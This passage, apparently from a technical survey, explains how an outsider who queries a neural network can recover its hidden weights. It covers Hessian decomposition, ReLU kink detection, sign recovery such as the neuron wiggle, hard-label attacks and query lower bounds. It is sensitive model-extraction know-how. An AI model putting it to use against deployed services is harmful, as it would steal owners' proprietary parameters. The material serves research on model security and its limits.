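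The Hessians in the GELU example don't determine the sign of the weight vector. Replacing v_j with −v_j would move the peak to −0.5 and give a bias of 1, which fits the Hessians equally well. Third derivatives don't determine the sign either.

The reason is an identity that both GELU and SiLU satisfy:

g(z) − g(−z) = z.

SiLU is z times the logistic sigmoid, and GELU is z times the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In both cases, the values of the second factor at z and −z sum to 1, which gives the identity, so the straight-line part of each function is z/2. Shi and Fu (2026) point out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* that the tanh-based approximation of GELU that many programs use also satisfies the identity.

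Reversing the signs of a neuron's weight vector and bias therefore changes its term by a_j(w_j·x + b_j). This is a linear function plus a constant, so it doesn't affect any derivative of order two or higher. For example, a SiLU neuron with weight 1 and bias 0.5 outputs 0.311 at x = 0 and 1.226 at x = 1. With weight −1 and bias −0.5, it outputs −0.189 and −0.274. The differences are 0.5 and 1.5, the values of x + 0.5 at those two points.

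The theorem of Fornasier and colleagues requires the activation function's second derivative to be strictly increasing or decreasing on an interval around zero. This excludes these activation functions, because their second derivatives are even. The requirement matters for finding the signs and biases, but the proof for the directions doesn't use it. That proof uses bounds on the derivatives and the condition on α.

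### When the gradient determines the signs

The missing information is in the linear part of f. Suppose the outsider knows every output weight and has recovered each pair (w_j, b_j) up to a common sign, as (v_j, c_j). Here v_j includes the length of the weight vector. Let e(z) = g(z) − z/2 be the even part of g, and let s_j be 1 if the recovered sign is correct and −1 if it is not. Then

f(x) − [a_1 e(v_1·x + c_1) + ... + a_m e(v_m·x + c_m)] = ½[s_1a_1(v_1·x + c_1) + ... + s_ma_m(v_m·x + c_m)].

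The outsider can calculate the left side from a query and the recovered parameters. The right side is linear in x, and its slopes give d equations for the m signs. Its constant term gives one more equation, unless the network has an unknown output bias.

These equations have a unique solution if there are at most d neurons and their weight vectors are independent. With more neurons, they have infinitely many real solutions, but the signs can only be 1 or −1, and usually only one sign pattern fits exact data. Finding that pattern can be hard because it is a version of the subset-sum problem, in which one must find numbers in a set that add up to a given total. No efficient way to solve that problem in general is known.

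Measurement error can make the signs impossible to determine. Fifty slopes with five accurate digits each have about 10²⁵⁰ distinguishable combinations, but 1,000 neurons have about 10³⁰¹ sign patterns. Many patterns must then give the same measured slopes, and the constant term adds far too little information to distinguish them.

Some networks have more than one valid sign pattern even with exact data. Reversing a group of neurons leaves f unchanged if their vectors a_jw_j add up to zero and their products a_jb_j do too. With one input, for example,

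2g(x) − g(2x) = 2g(−x) − g(−2x)

holds for both GELU and SiLU. No set of queries can tell these two networks apart.

Additional outputs make the signs much easier to find. A network with k outputs has d slopes per output, which give d·k equations for the same m signs. If m is at most d·k and the equations are independent, the outsider can find all the signs by solving a linear system. A transformer block with 64 inputs and 64 outputs has 4,096 slopes, so in principle this method could find the signs of up to 4,096 neurons. The equations must also be well-conditioned, because errors in the recovered lengths and output weights carry over to the signs.

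Shi and Fu use a linear system of this kind for gated blocks, a variant in which each neuron's activation is multiplied by a second linear function of the input. Reversing a neuron's sign in a gated block changes the output by a product of two linear functions, which is quadratic, so the sign does affect the Hessian. Each output also gives many more equations. They solve for the signs as if they could be any real numbers, then round them to 1 or −1. In six layers of the language model Qwen3-0.6B, each with 3,072 neurons, this gave the correct sign for every neuron when the outputs had 64-bit precision.

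An outsider who only wants a working copy of an ungated network can skip the signs. They can choose any signs, measure the remaining linear function with d + 1 queries and add it to the copy. The same identity even lets two extra neurons represent this function, since

v·x + c = g(v·x + c) − g(−v·x − c).

The copy then has m + 2 neurons and gives the same outputs as the target, although many of its weight vectors may point in the opposite direction.

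## What replaces second derivatives when the activation is ReLU?

A ReLU network with one hidden layer is piecewise linear. Its slope is constant until a neuron switches on or off, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere and contains no information about the weights. That information is in the kinks, the points where a neuron switches and the slope jumps.

Take the single neuron

f(x) = 3 max(0, 2x_1 + x_2 − 1).

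The neuron is off at (0.4, 0), where the gradient is (0, 0), and on at (0.6, 0), where the gradient is (6, 3). It switches at (0.5, 0), where the gradient jumps by (6, 3), which is the output weight 3 times the weight vector (2, 1). The outsider can't recover the 3 and the (2, 1) separately because of ReLU's scale ambiguity.

The same holds in a larger network. When the input crosses only neuron j's kink, the other neurons contribute the same amount to the gradient on both sides, so the gradient changes by a_jw_j or −a_jw_j, depending on the direction of crossing.

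### Recovering a hidden layer from its kinks

Adding a second neuron gives a ReLU version of the earlier tanh network:

f(x) = 3 max(0, 2x_1 + x_2 − 1) − 2 max(0, x_1 − x_2 + 0.5).

The outsider evaluates the network along a line in the input space, here x_2 = 0. Along this line the output has two kinks, where its slope changes from 0 to −2 (at x_1 = −0.5) and from −2 to 4 (at x_1 = 0.5). Neuron j has its kinks where w_j·x + b_j = 0, which is a hyperplane (a line for two inputs, a plane for three). A line in a random direction crosses each hyperplane once, so a long enough line crosses the hyperplane of every neuron.

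To find a kink, the outsider compares the slopes at the two ends of an interval. If the slopes differ, there is a kink in between, and binary search narrows down its position. If there is only one kink, it is faster to extend the two straight pieces until they meet. At x_1 = 0 the output is −1 with slope −2, and at x_1 = 1 it is 0 with slope 4. The lines −1 − 2x_1 and 4x_1 − 4 meet at x_1 = 0.5, where both equal −2. A query at (0.5, 0) returns −2, and any other value would have meant that the interval contains more than one kink.

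The outsider then estimates the gradient on each side of the kink with finite differences. At (0.5, 0) the gradient changes from (−2, 2) to (4, 5), a jump of (6, 3). The neuron's input is zero at the kink, so the bias that goes with (6, 3) is −(6·0.5 + 3·0) = −3. This gives 6x_1 + 3x_2 − 3, which is correct up to sign.

Carlini and colleagues measure the jump with a second difference centred on the kink. For a direction u,

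[f(x + hu) − 2f(x) + f(x − hu)] / h = a_j |w_j·u|.

The formula divides by h instead of h² because the output's slope jumps at a single point rather than changing gradually. At (−0.5, 0), where the second neuron switches, it gives −2 along x_1 and −2 along x_2. The output weight is therefore negative, and the neuron's two input weights have the same size. The absolute value removes their signs, so the outsider also measures along (1, 1), where matching signs would give −4. The result is 0, so the input weights have opposite signs, as in (1, −1).

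Kinks also make the numerical problem easier. Finite differences have no truncation error within a linear piece, so the outsider can use the largest h that fits in the piece. With outputs rounded to four decimals and h = 0.4, each slope in the example is accurate to about 0.0001, while the best error bound for a second derivative of a smooth network was 0.008. The slope error is also proportional to tau, whereas the second-derivative bound is proportional to its square root. But a network with many neurons has short pieces. If 1,000 kinks lie along ten units of a line, the average gap is 0.01, and with h = 0.005 the error in a slope can reach 0.01.

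### Finding the signs

The jump is the same whichever side of the kink is active, so it can't be used to identify the active side. For example, replacing 2x_1 + x_2 − 1 with its negative would still give a jump of (6, 3) at (0.5, 0), because the slope would go from (−6, −3) to zero.

If the weight vectors are linearly independent, Carlini and colleagues find the sign by changing one neuron's input while keeping the others fixed. In the example, moving in the direction (1, 1) leaves x_1 − x_2 + 0.5 unchanged. Along this direction, the output is −2 at the kink (0.5, 0), −1.1 at (0.6, 0.1), and −2 again at (0.4, −0.1). The first neuron is therefore off at (0.4, −0.1), and its weight vector is (6, 3) rather than (−6, −3).

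Like GELU and SiLU, ReLU satisfies g(z) − g(−z) = z. With one hidden layer, the outsider can therefore solve the same linear equations for the signs, or skip the signs and add the missing linear function to the copy. As before, some networks have more than one valid sign pattern.

In practice, the kink method recovers weights accurately when the network's outputs are accurate. Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with 784 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, trained on images of handwritten digits, from about 3 million queries, or about 30 for each of its 100,480 parameters. The largest error in any weight was about 10⁻⁹, while the earlier kink method of Jagielski and colleagues left errors of about 0.3 on the same architecture.

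### Kinks that cancel or lie close together

These experiments used trained networks, whose kinks happened to be easy to find. The earliest guarantee, by Milli and colleagues (2019), required linearly independent weight vectors, which excluded networks with more neurons than inputs. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) makes the milder assumption that the parameters are in general position, meaning that they avoid certain coincidences. Under this assumption, its algorithm recovers a one-hidden-layer network exactly in polynomial time. It also handles many networks with two hidden layers, including most whose first hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the second hidden layer.

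Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that makes no such assumption. They show why binary search can fail with an example of three neurons whose outputs cancel almost everywhere. With numbers filled in, it is

f(x) = max(0, x − 0.3) + max(0, x − 0.31) − max(0, 2x − 0.61).

This function is zero except between 0.3 and 0.31, where it rises to 0.005 and falls back. A binary search on the interval from −1 to 1 compares the slopes at −1, 0 and 1. All three are zero, so the search stops without finding the bump. Queries are certain to find it only if they are less than 0.01 apart, which requires about 200 queries on this interval.

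Overcomplete networks can produce this cancellation along many lines, even though it looks contrived with one input. The gradient at any input is a weighted sum of the active neurons' weight vectors. If the neurons' weight vectors are linearly dependent, different sets of active neurons can give the same sum, so the slope along a line can change and later return to its earlier value.

Their theorem covers every network of this form with output weights of 1 or −1, a restriction that loses no generality because of the scale ambiguity. If the weight vectors have length at most R and the biases are bounded by B, then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm returns a one-hidden-layer network whose mean squared difference from the target is at most ε for standard normal inputs. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, m, R, B, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

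The algorithm divides a random line into equal intervals rather than searching for individual kinks. It estimates the gradient and the constant term of f at each midpoint, then takes differences between these estimates. Each difference defines a candidate neuron. The algorithm then uses linear regression to find output weights for which the weighted sum of the candidates fits the target.

When several neurons switch between two midpoints, the difference merges them into one candidate. For example, if max(0, x − 0.300) and max(0, x − 0.301) both switch between the same two midpoints, the slope changes by 2 and the constant term by −0.601. The candidate is then max(0, 2x − 0.601), which differs from the sum of the two neurons by at most 0.0005. Most of the proof shows that merging is harmless in general. Kinks too close to separate on a random line come from clusters of similar neurons, and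 a much smaller network can approximate each cluster.

For this reason, the guarantee covers the function, not the parameters. No bounded number of queries could recover all the parameters of every network, because two neurons can be arbitrarily similar. The algorithm may also miss features that barely affect the average. A copy that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ on the bump, so it would be acceptable with ε = 10⁻⁶.

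A narrower bump takes more queries to find, but missing it matters only for a smaller ε. In this family of examples, the necessary number of queries grows as ε^(−1/3), while binary search would need only on the order of log(1/ε). Multiplying the whole function by 1,000 raises the error of the zero copy to about 0.03 without widening the bump, so the number of queries must also depend on the size of the weights.

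### Averages in place of kinks

NN-LIFT estimated derivatives by averaging outputs over random inputs. Its analysis requires a smoother activation function than ReLU, but averaging itself smooths the kinks. For one standard normal input, the average of max(0, x + b) is

bΦ(b) + φ(b),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. This is a smooth function of the bias b, even though ReLU has a corner. Its first derivative is Φ(b), and the next three are φ(b), −bφ(b) and (b² − 1)φ(b).

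By Stein's identity, an outsider can measure these derivatives by averaging f(x) multiplied by Hermite polynomials, such as x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. With d inputs, each average is a tensor called a Hermite coefficient. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, show that if the weight vectors have length one, the coefficient of order k ≥ 2 is

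c_1 w_1^⊗k + ... + c_m w_m^⊗k, where c_j = (−1)^k a_j He_(k−2)(b_j) φ(b_j).

The first three polynomials He_0, He_1 and He_2 are 1, b and b² − 1. The tensors have the same form as the derivatives of a smooth network, so simultaneous diagonalization applies to them. For an output weight of 1, the numbers c_j are:

| Bias | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0 | −0.399 |
| 0.5 | 0.352 | −0.176 | −0.264 |
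| 1 | 0.242 | −0.242 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | −0.013 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | −7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

A neuron with bias 0 is missing from the third-order tensor, and one with bias 1 or −1 is missing from the fourth-order tensor. Awasthi and colleagues therefore decompose both tensors and combine the directions they find. This works because consecutive Hermite polynomials have no common zeros.

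Once the directions are known, solving linear equations gives each neuron's c_j at orders 2 and 3. The bias is minus the third-order c_j divided by the second-order c_j. In the row for bias 0.5, this is 0.176/0.352 = 0.5. Dividing the second-order c_j by φ(0.5) then gives the output weight, 1.

If the weight vectors are linearly independent, the outsider can recover their signs from the first-order coefficient, which is the sum of a_jΦ(b_j)w_j. The decomposition returns v_j, which is either w_j or −w_j. The outsider writes the first-order coefficient as a sum of z_ja_jv_j and solves for z_j. Since Φ is always positive, z_j is negative exactly when v_j = −w_j.

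### Where the averages fall short

When there are more neurons than inputs, Awasthi and colleagues use tensors of orders 5 and 6, which can handle about d²/2 neurons for d inputs (2,059 for 64 inputs) after a small random perturbation of the weight vectors. This recovers the directions only up to sign, and the first-order coefficient may not determine the signs. The amount of computation is polynomial but still large. For 64 inputs, the sixth-order tensor has about 120 million distinct entries, and the outsider has to estimate each one by averaging.

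Large biases also make neurons hard to recover from samples. A neuron with bias 5 is active for all but about 3 in 10 million standard normal inputs, so it behaves like a linear function. Its second-order number is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and reducing the sampling error to that size would take more than 10¹³ samples. If several neurons are nearly always active, only the sum of their linear functions can be estimated from the samples. A neuron with bias −5 is almost always off, so it barely affects the outputs.

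Awasthi and colleagues recover the neurons with moderate biases, up to sign, and fit one linear function to everything else. As with GELU and SiLU, two extra neurons can represent this function. The copy's error is small on normally distributed inputs but may be large on inputs far from zero, where the neurons with large biases switch on or off. An outsider who chooses the inputs can again move the centre of the normal distribution, here to a point μ near such a neuron's kink, which changes that neuron's effective bias to b_j + w_j·μ.

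Some condition on the weights is probably unavoidable with random samples. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound for algorithms that use samples only through averages, as tensor methods do. When the output weights are arbitrary, the resources these algorithms need grow at least as fast as d raised to a power proportional to m. The algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka needs only polynomially many queries for any network, so choosing the inputs seems to make the problem fundamentally easier.

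### From one hidden layer to many

Cryptographers adopted the kink method because a deep network resembles a block cipher, which alternates linear and nonlinear steps and incorporates a secret key into them. Carlini and colleagues recover a deep ReLU network one layer at a time. Once they know the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and treat those outputs as inputs to the rest of the network.

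In a deep network, a kink on a line may come from a neuron in any layer. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculate a candidate weight vector at many kinks. The vectors have the same direction when the kinks come from the same first-layer neuron, but rarely agree when they come from deeper neurons. Repeated directions therefore identify the first layer.

Deeper layers are harder to recover because about half the neurons in the previous layer are typically off at any given kink. A neuron that is off outputs zero, so the weight connecting it to the next layer's neuron can't be measured at that kink. The outsider has to combine partial weight vectors from several kinks of the same neuron. Errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer can become 10⁻⁴ in the second, which is enough to prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues therefore refine each layer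 to roughly twice as many correct bits before starting the next.

The signs were the main obstacle. A linear function can't make up for a wrong sign in a deep network, because the next layer applies ReLU to the result. When a layer was too wide to control each neuron separately, Carlini and colleagues had to try every sign pattern, which means 2^256 patterns for a layer of 256 neurons.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues replaced this search with a statistical test called the neuron wiggle. The test starts at a kink of the target neuron, with a small step chosen to change that neuron's input much more than the inputs of the others in the layer. With 256 neurons, each of the other inputs changes by about a sixteenth as much. The test takes the step in both directions and compares the changes in the network's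 output. The larger change is usually on the target's active side, because ReLU blocks the target's change on the other side. A single comparison can be wrong, so they combined the results from 200 inputs per neuron.

One experiment tested sign recovery on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, which classifies small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Recovering the signs took 32 minutes on 256 processor cores, with other techniques used for the first and last hidden layers. The experiment covered only the signs, so it was not a complete extraction of the network.

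Foerster and colleagues later combined both steps in a complete attack on a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, using brute force to find the signs that the wiggle left uncertain. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) replaces the brute force with two polynomial-time methods used together. It also corrects flaws that had limited weight recovery to very shallow networks, and describes the result as the first complete extraction in polynomial time.

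### When the service returns only labels

All of these attacks need raw outputs, because labels such as "dog" or "car" don't reveal slopes. An outsider who sees only labels can still find the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues use the fact that this boundary is also made of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a kink.

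Attacks that see only labels follow the decision boundary until its direction changes. With three inputs, the boundary bends along a line in the plane where some neuron switches on or off. It takes two non-parallel lines from the same neuron to determine that plane, and the neuron's weight vector is perpendicular to it. *Extraction meets Distillation* proves the corresponding result for any larger number of inputs. Labels give less information about the output layer, because multiplying all class scores by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the label.

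The known results differ widely in scale and in what they recovered:

| Source | Access | Largest network | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2020), one hidden layer | raw 64-bit outputs | 128 neurons, 100,480 parameters | about 3 million queries, under an hour |
| Carlini and colleagues (2020), several hidden layers | raw 64-bit outputs | layers of 40 and 20 neurons, 4,020 parameters | about 370,000 queries |
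| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | raw 64-bit outputs | eight layers of 256 neurons, signs only | 32 minutes on 256 cores |
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues | labels | three layers of 256 neurons and one of 64, 935,370 parameters | polynomial time and queries, one server with GPU support |

An earlier label-only attack, *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), had recovered at most four neurons.

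In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute the claim that extraction is polynomial. That claim assumes that the outsider can find bends for every neuron with a polynomial number of queries. In trained networks with high accuracy, they found neurons that stayed active throughout many queries, and the number of queries needed to see one become inactive grew exponentially with depth.

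The attack can ignore a neuron that is always off, since it contributes nothing to the output. A neuron that is always on passes a linear function of the previous layer to the next layer, and the other neurons' outputs generally can't reproduce that function, so ignoring even one such neuron can stop the attack. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no always-on neurons in their trained networks, so the severity of this problem may depend heavily on the network.

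Ito and colleagues recover the effect of these neurons from bends in the next layer, which are easier to find. The copy matches the original network's outputs as long as the neurons that never switched during the attack still don't switch.

Complete label-only attacks that address these problems have so far worked on much smaller networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) extracts trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons. It recovers every neuron except those that are always or almost always off, and the copies give the same label as the originals on more than 98 percent of normally distributed inputs. Collecting the bends still takes many queries. *Normal Alignment* (2026) improves the sign step and avoids an exponential search.

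*Extraction meets Distillation* builds on the code of Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, but several stages of its implementation read the network's gradients, internal values and true weights. Even with this access, its copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56 and 58 percent of labels.

### Unknown architectures and other outputs

Most of these attacks assume that the outsider knows the number of layers and their widths. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove this assumption for raw outputs. They guess a layer's width, run part of the attack and look for signs that the guess is wrong. If they guess 45 neurons for a layer that has 40, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in five zeros. If the guess is too small, the test that moves one neuron's input fails,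 because the output changes in both directions. They carried out complete attacks on a range of deep ReLU networks, including some whose layers are wider than their inputs. For a single hidden layer, Daniely and Granot's algorithm already worked when the width was unknown.

The kink method also extends to PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope s instead of setting them to zero. The gradient then jumps by (1 − s)a_jw_j, which still reveals the direction of the weight vector. But the usual sign test fails because the output changes on both sides of the kink. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) find the sign and the slope together. Their attack also works if the service returns only the probabilities of the most likely classes, but it fails when hidden layers are much wider than the layers before them. They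 found the same limitation in earlier attacks based on second differences.

Having several outputs makes the weights easier to measure, as it did with Hessians. Suppose a neuron has weight vector (2, 1) and output weights 3 and −1. The gradients of the two outputs then jump by (6, 3) and (−2, −1). Stacked as rows, these jumps form a rank-one matrix, and each row estimates the same direction. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) combines the rows with a singular value decomposition, which finds the rank-one matrix closest to the measurements. This takes no extra queries and recovered the weights more accurately than a single output did, especially in 32-bit arithmetic. For one hidden layer, the columns also give the ratio of the neuron's output weights, here 3 to −1.

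Abad and colleagues also tried longer steps to reduce the effect of rounding. This helps only if the outsider can tell whether a step stays within one linear piece. In low-precision arithmetic, steps that crossed a kink sometimes passed their test, which made the estimates worse.

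## When does recovery fail, and how many queries must any method spend?

A network with d inputs, m hidden neurons and one output has m(d + 2) parameters, because each neuron has d input weights, a bias and an output weight. Each query gives one equation for these unknowns, so an outsider who knows nothing else about the parameters needs at least m(d + 2) queries. For example, the tanh network with two inputs and two neurons has eight parameters. After seven queries, a curve of other parameter values generally still fits the outputs, even if the outsider chose each input after seeing the earlier outputs.

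When outputs are exact, the amount of information in the queries rarely limits recovery. For analytic activation functions such as tanh, Sarangi and colleagues' theorem implies that 2m(d + 2) + 1 generic queries determine the function, which is only about twice the minimum.

The minimum depends on the type of network. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged, so the minimum for ReLU networks is m(d + 1) queries by this count. A network with k outputs returns k numbers per query but also has k output weights per neuron, so its minimum is m(d + 1 + k)/k. With 64 inputs, 64 outputs and 256 neurons, that is 516 queries.

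The count also assumes that parameters can be any real numbers. If the network stores its weights in 16 bits and returns outputs in 64 bits, one output could in principle carry as much information as four weights, and the minimum number of queries would fall to a quarter. The methods discussed here don't exploit this.

### How close the methods come to the minimum

Simultaneous diagonalization comes close to the minimum number of queries. Measuring two Hessians with the one-sided formula takes (d + 1)(d + 2) queries for d inputs. With 64 inputs and 64 neurons, that is 4,290 queries, and the minimum is 4,224. The two Hessians have d(d + 1) distinct entries, which equals the number of unknowns they must determine. Of these unknowns, d(d − 1) are for the weight directions and 2d are for the coefficients. The same queries also give two gradients, which supply equations for the lengths, biases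 and output weights. But the one-sided formula needs very accurate outputs.

Recovery takes more queries when a network has more neurons than inputs. The subspace power method needs at least m Hessians, because fewer can't span a space of dimension m. Estimating these Hessians alone takes about d/2 times the minimum number of queries.

Methods that use random samples have different resource requirements. *On the Connection Between Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks and Tensor Decomposition* (Mondelli and Montanari, 2018) summarizes the requirements for NN-LIFT and for a method by Zhong and co-authors that uses tensor decomposition followed by gradient descent. The method in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2024) makes no assumption about the directions of the weight vectors, but it needs much greater resources. In the table,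 ε is the allowed error, and "order" means that the formula omits constants.

| Method | Queries or samples | Main assumptions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum from counting unknowns | m(d + 2) queries | real-valued parameters, one output | proved |
| Sarangi and colleagues | 2m(d + 2) + 1 queries | analytic g, exact outputs; no way to compute the parameters | proved |
| Two one-sided Hessians | (d + 1)(d + 2) queries | m ≤ d, independent weight vectors, distinct ratios, very accurate outputs | counted |
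| Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies | N(d + 1) + N(m + 1)(m + 2)/2 queries for N sampled inputs | m ≤ d, gradients and Hessians that vary enough | proved, with high probability |
| Fornasier, Klock and colleagues | order d m² log² m queries | random weight vectors of length one, output weights 1, known m, exact outputs, α > 0 | proved, with high probability |
| The same method | about 22 million queries for d = 50, m = 1,000 | random tanh network | experiment |
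| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | about 3 million queries for d = 784, m = 128 | trained ReLU network, 64-bit outputs | experiment |
| Chen, Klivans and Meka | polynomial in d, m, 1/ε and the size of the parameters | any ReLU network; copies the function only | proved |
| Janzamin and colleagues | order d³/ε² samples, times a polynomial in m | independent weight vectors, known input density | proved |
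| Zhong and co-authors | order d log(1/ε) samples, times a polynomial in m | m ≤ d, normal inputs | proved |
| Diakonikolas and Kane | (dm/ε) to a power of order m, in samples | ReLU without biases, normal inputs; copies the function only | proved |

The two experiments used about 440 and 30 queries per parameter. The proved bounds can be far from what a method needs in practice. With a constant of 1, the formula d m² log² m would give 2.4 billion queries for the tanh experiment, about a hundred times as many as it used.

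### Nearly parallel weight vectors

Most of these query counts apply to neurons that are easy to tell apart. A more accurate estimate of the Hessian lets the outsider separate neurons that are more alike. At the best step size and with moderate higher derivatives, the estimated entries are accurate to about 0.008 for outputs rounded to four decimals and to about 10⁻⁸ for 64-bit outputs.

Suppose two weight vectors of length one lie 1 degree to either side of (1, 0), and both have coefficient 1. Their terms in the Hessian add up to

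[1.9994 0]
[0 0.0006].

A single neuron along (1, 0) with coefficient 2 would give almost the same matrix, with 0 in place of 0.0006. An error of 0.008 hides the difference. The small entry grows with the square of the angle between the vectors, and it exceeds 0.008 only when they are more than 7 degrees apart. With 64-bit outputs, they need to be only about 0.009 degrees apart.

Measuring at other inputs helps only partly. If the coefficients are 2 and 1, the off-diagonal entries become 0.017, which is large enough to measure. The apparent direction of the single neuron then shifts slightly between inputs, so the outsider can infer that there are two neurons. But recovering their individual directions still depends on the small entry in the corner.

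### Neurons with almost no curvature

A tanh neuron with a large bias can be almost undetectable in most of the Hessians that the outsider measures. For example, if a neuron has a unit weight vector w, output weight 1 and bias 5, the input to tanh is between 4 and 6 whenever w·x lies between −1 and 1. The second derivative of tanh in that range is at most 0.0027 in absolute value, which is below the measurement error when outputs are given to four decimals.

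The second derivative exceeds the error of 0.008 only when w·x is below about −1.55, which happens for about 6 percent of standard normal inputs. Even at w·x = −2 it is only about 0.02. The curvature becomes strong near w·x = −4, a value that standard normal inputs reach about 3 times in 100,000. The experiment with 1,000 neurons used 3,913 random inputs, so for a neuron like this, the chance of w·x reaching −4 at least once would have been only 12 percent. The outsider can spread the inputs more widely. Multiplying them by 5 puts the argument of tanh between −3 and 1 for about 16 percent of inputs, and in that range the second derivative is mostly large enough to measure. But neurons with longer weight vectors are then more often in their own flat regions, so it makes sense to use several scales.

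Fornasier, Klock and colleagues sketch how one might prove that the Hessians vary enough (α > 0) when the weight vectors are random, but they leave the proof as an open question.

### Small output weights

A neuron with a small output weight has small coefficients in every Hessian. To see the effect, take the earlier pair of Hessians with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiply the second neuron's output weight by a factor. The ratios of the coefficients stay at 2 and 1/3, because the factor cancels. With the same error as before, 0.01 in both off-diagonal entries of H_a, the recovered directions are wrong by the following angles:

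| Factor | Error in w_1 | Error in w_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3° | 0.1° |
| 0.1 | 0.3° | 1° |
| 0.01 | 0.3° | 13° |
| 0.001 | 0.3° | 76° |

Recovery of a weak neuron can therefore fail even when the ratios are well separated. The strong neuron is unaffected, so the outsider may recover most of a network accurately but get a few directions completely wrong.

A short weight vector has a similar effect, because the coefficient is proportional to the square of the vector's length in the Hessian and to its cube in the third-derivative tensor. Compared with a unit vector, a vector of length 0.1 reduces these coefficients by factors of 100 and 1,000.

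### Neurons that nearly cancel

Large output weights can also hide neurons, if the neurons' contributions nearly cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example

f(x) = max(0, u·x) + max(0, v·x) − max(0, (u + v)·x).

The function f is zero unless u·x and v·x have opposite signs. If the inputs are normally distributed, this happens for one input in 180 when u and v are 1 degree apart, and for one in 180,000 when they are 0.001 degrees apart. Multiplying all the output weights by a large number can make f as large as we like in this region, but it doesn't make the region easier to find.

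No fixed number of samples can therefore guarantee a small error relative to the size of f. Diakonikolas and Kane instead assume that the weight vectors have length one and that the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most 1, and they guarantee a small absolute error. They don't try to recover the span of the weight vectors, because cancellation can make that impossible with any realistic number of samples.

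An outsider who chooses the inputs can also miss the region, as in the earlier example of a narrow bump. When outputs are exact, tanh networks can't go undetected in this way, because an analytic function that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. But the remaining signal may be smaller than tau.

### When there is no best approximation

Because of cancellation, an inexact tensor may also have no closest sum of m rank-one terms, which is what an outsider would naturally look for. This problem doesn't arise for matrices, because a closest matrix of rank at most m always exists and the singular value decomposition finds it.

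Let T be the 2-by-2-by-2 tensor whose entries T_112, T_121 and T_211 are 1 and whose other entries are 0. It has rank three, meaning that no sum of two rank-one terms equals it. But the sum

n (1, 1/n)^⊗3 − n (1, 0)^⊗3

has only two terms and gets as close to T as we like when n is large:

| n | Coefficients | Angle between the vectors | Largest error in any entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 and −10 | 5.7° | 0.1 |
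| 100 | 100 and −100 | 0.57° | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 and −1,000 | 0.057° | 0.001 |

Every two-term approximation can be improved, so a search for the best one never converges. As the search continues, the coefficients grow without limit and the two directions approach each other.

The same thing happens with networks. As n grows, n tanh(x_1 + x_2/n) − n tanh(x_1) approaches x_2 times the derivative of tanh at x_1. No network with two tanh neurons computes this limit exactly, and fitting two neurons to it would make their output weights grow without bound.

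The outsider can prevent this by limiting the size of the coefficients. If the true neurons are well separated and the errors are small, a good decomposition also exists close to the true one. Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies nevertheless cite the problem as a reason to work with matrices. They add that algebraic algorithms can decompose many tensors with more terms than dimensions, but that nobody knew how measurement error affects these algorithms.

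### Why fitting a network can take too long

Most of the failures described so far come from inexact outputs. ReLU neurons that nearly cancel can also go undetected when the number of queries or samples is limited, even if the outputs are exact. Other results concern computing time and hold even if the outputs are exact and the outsider has unlimited data.

Training a neural network is NP-hard in the worst case, so an algorithm that was fast on every instance would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Blum and Rivest showed in 1989 that this holds even for a network of three neurons with on-off outputs, when the task is to decide whether any weights fit a given list of inputs and labels.

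This has little bearing on extraction, where the outputs come from an actual network and the outsider chooses the inputs. The list in such a proof can be contrived, and there may be no network that fits it.

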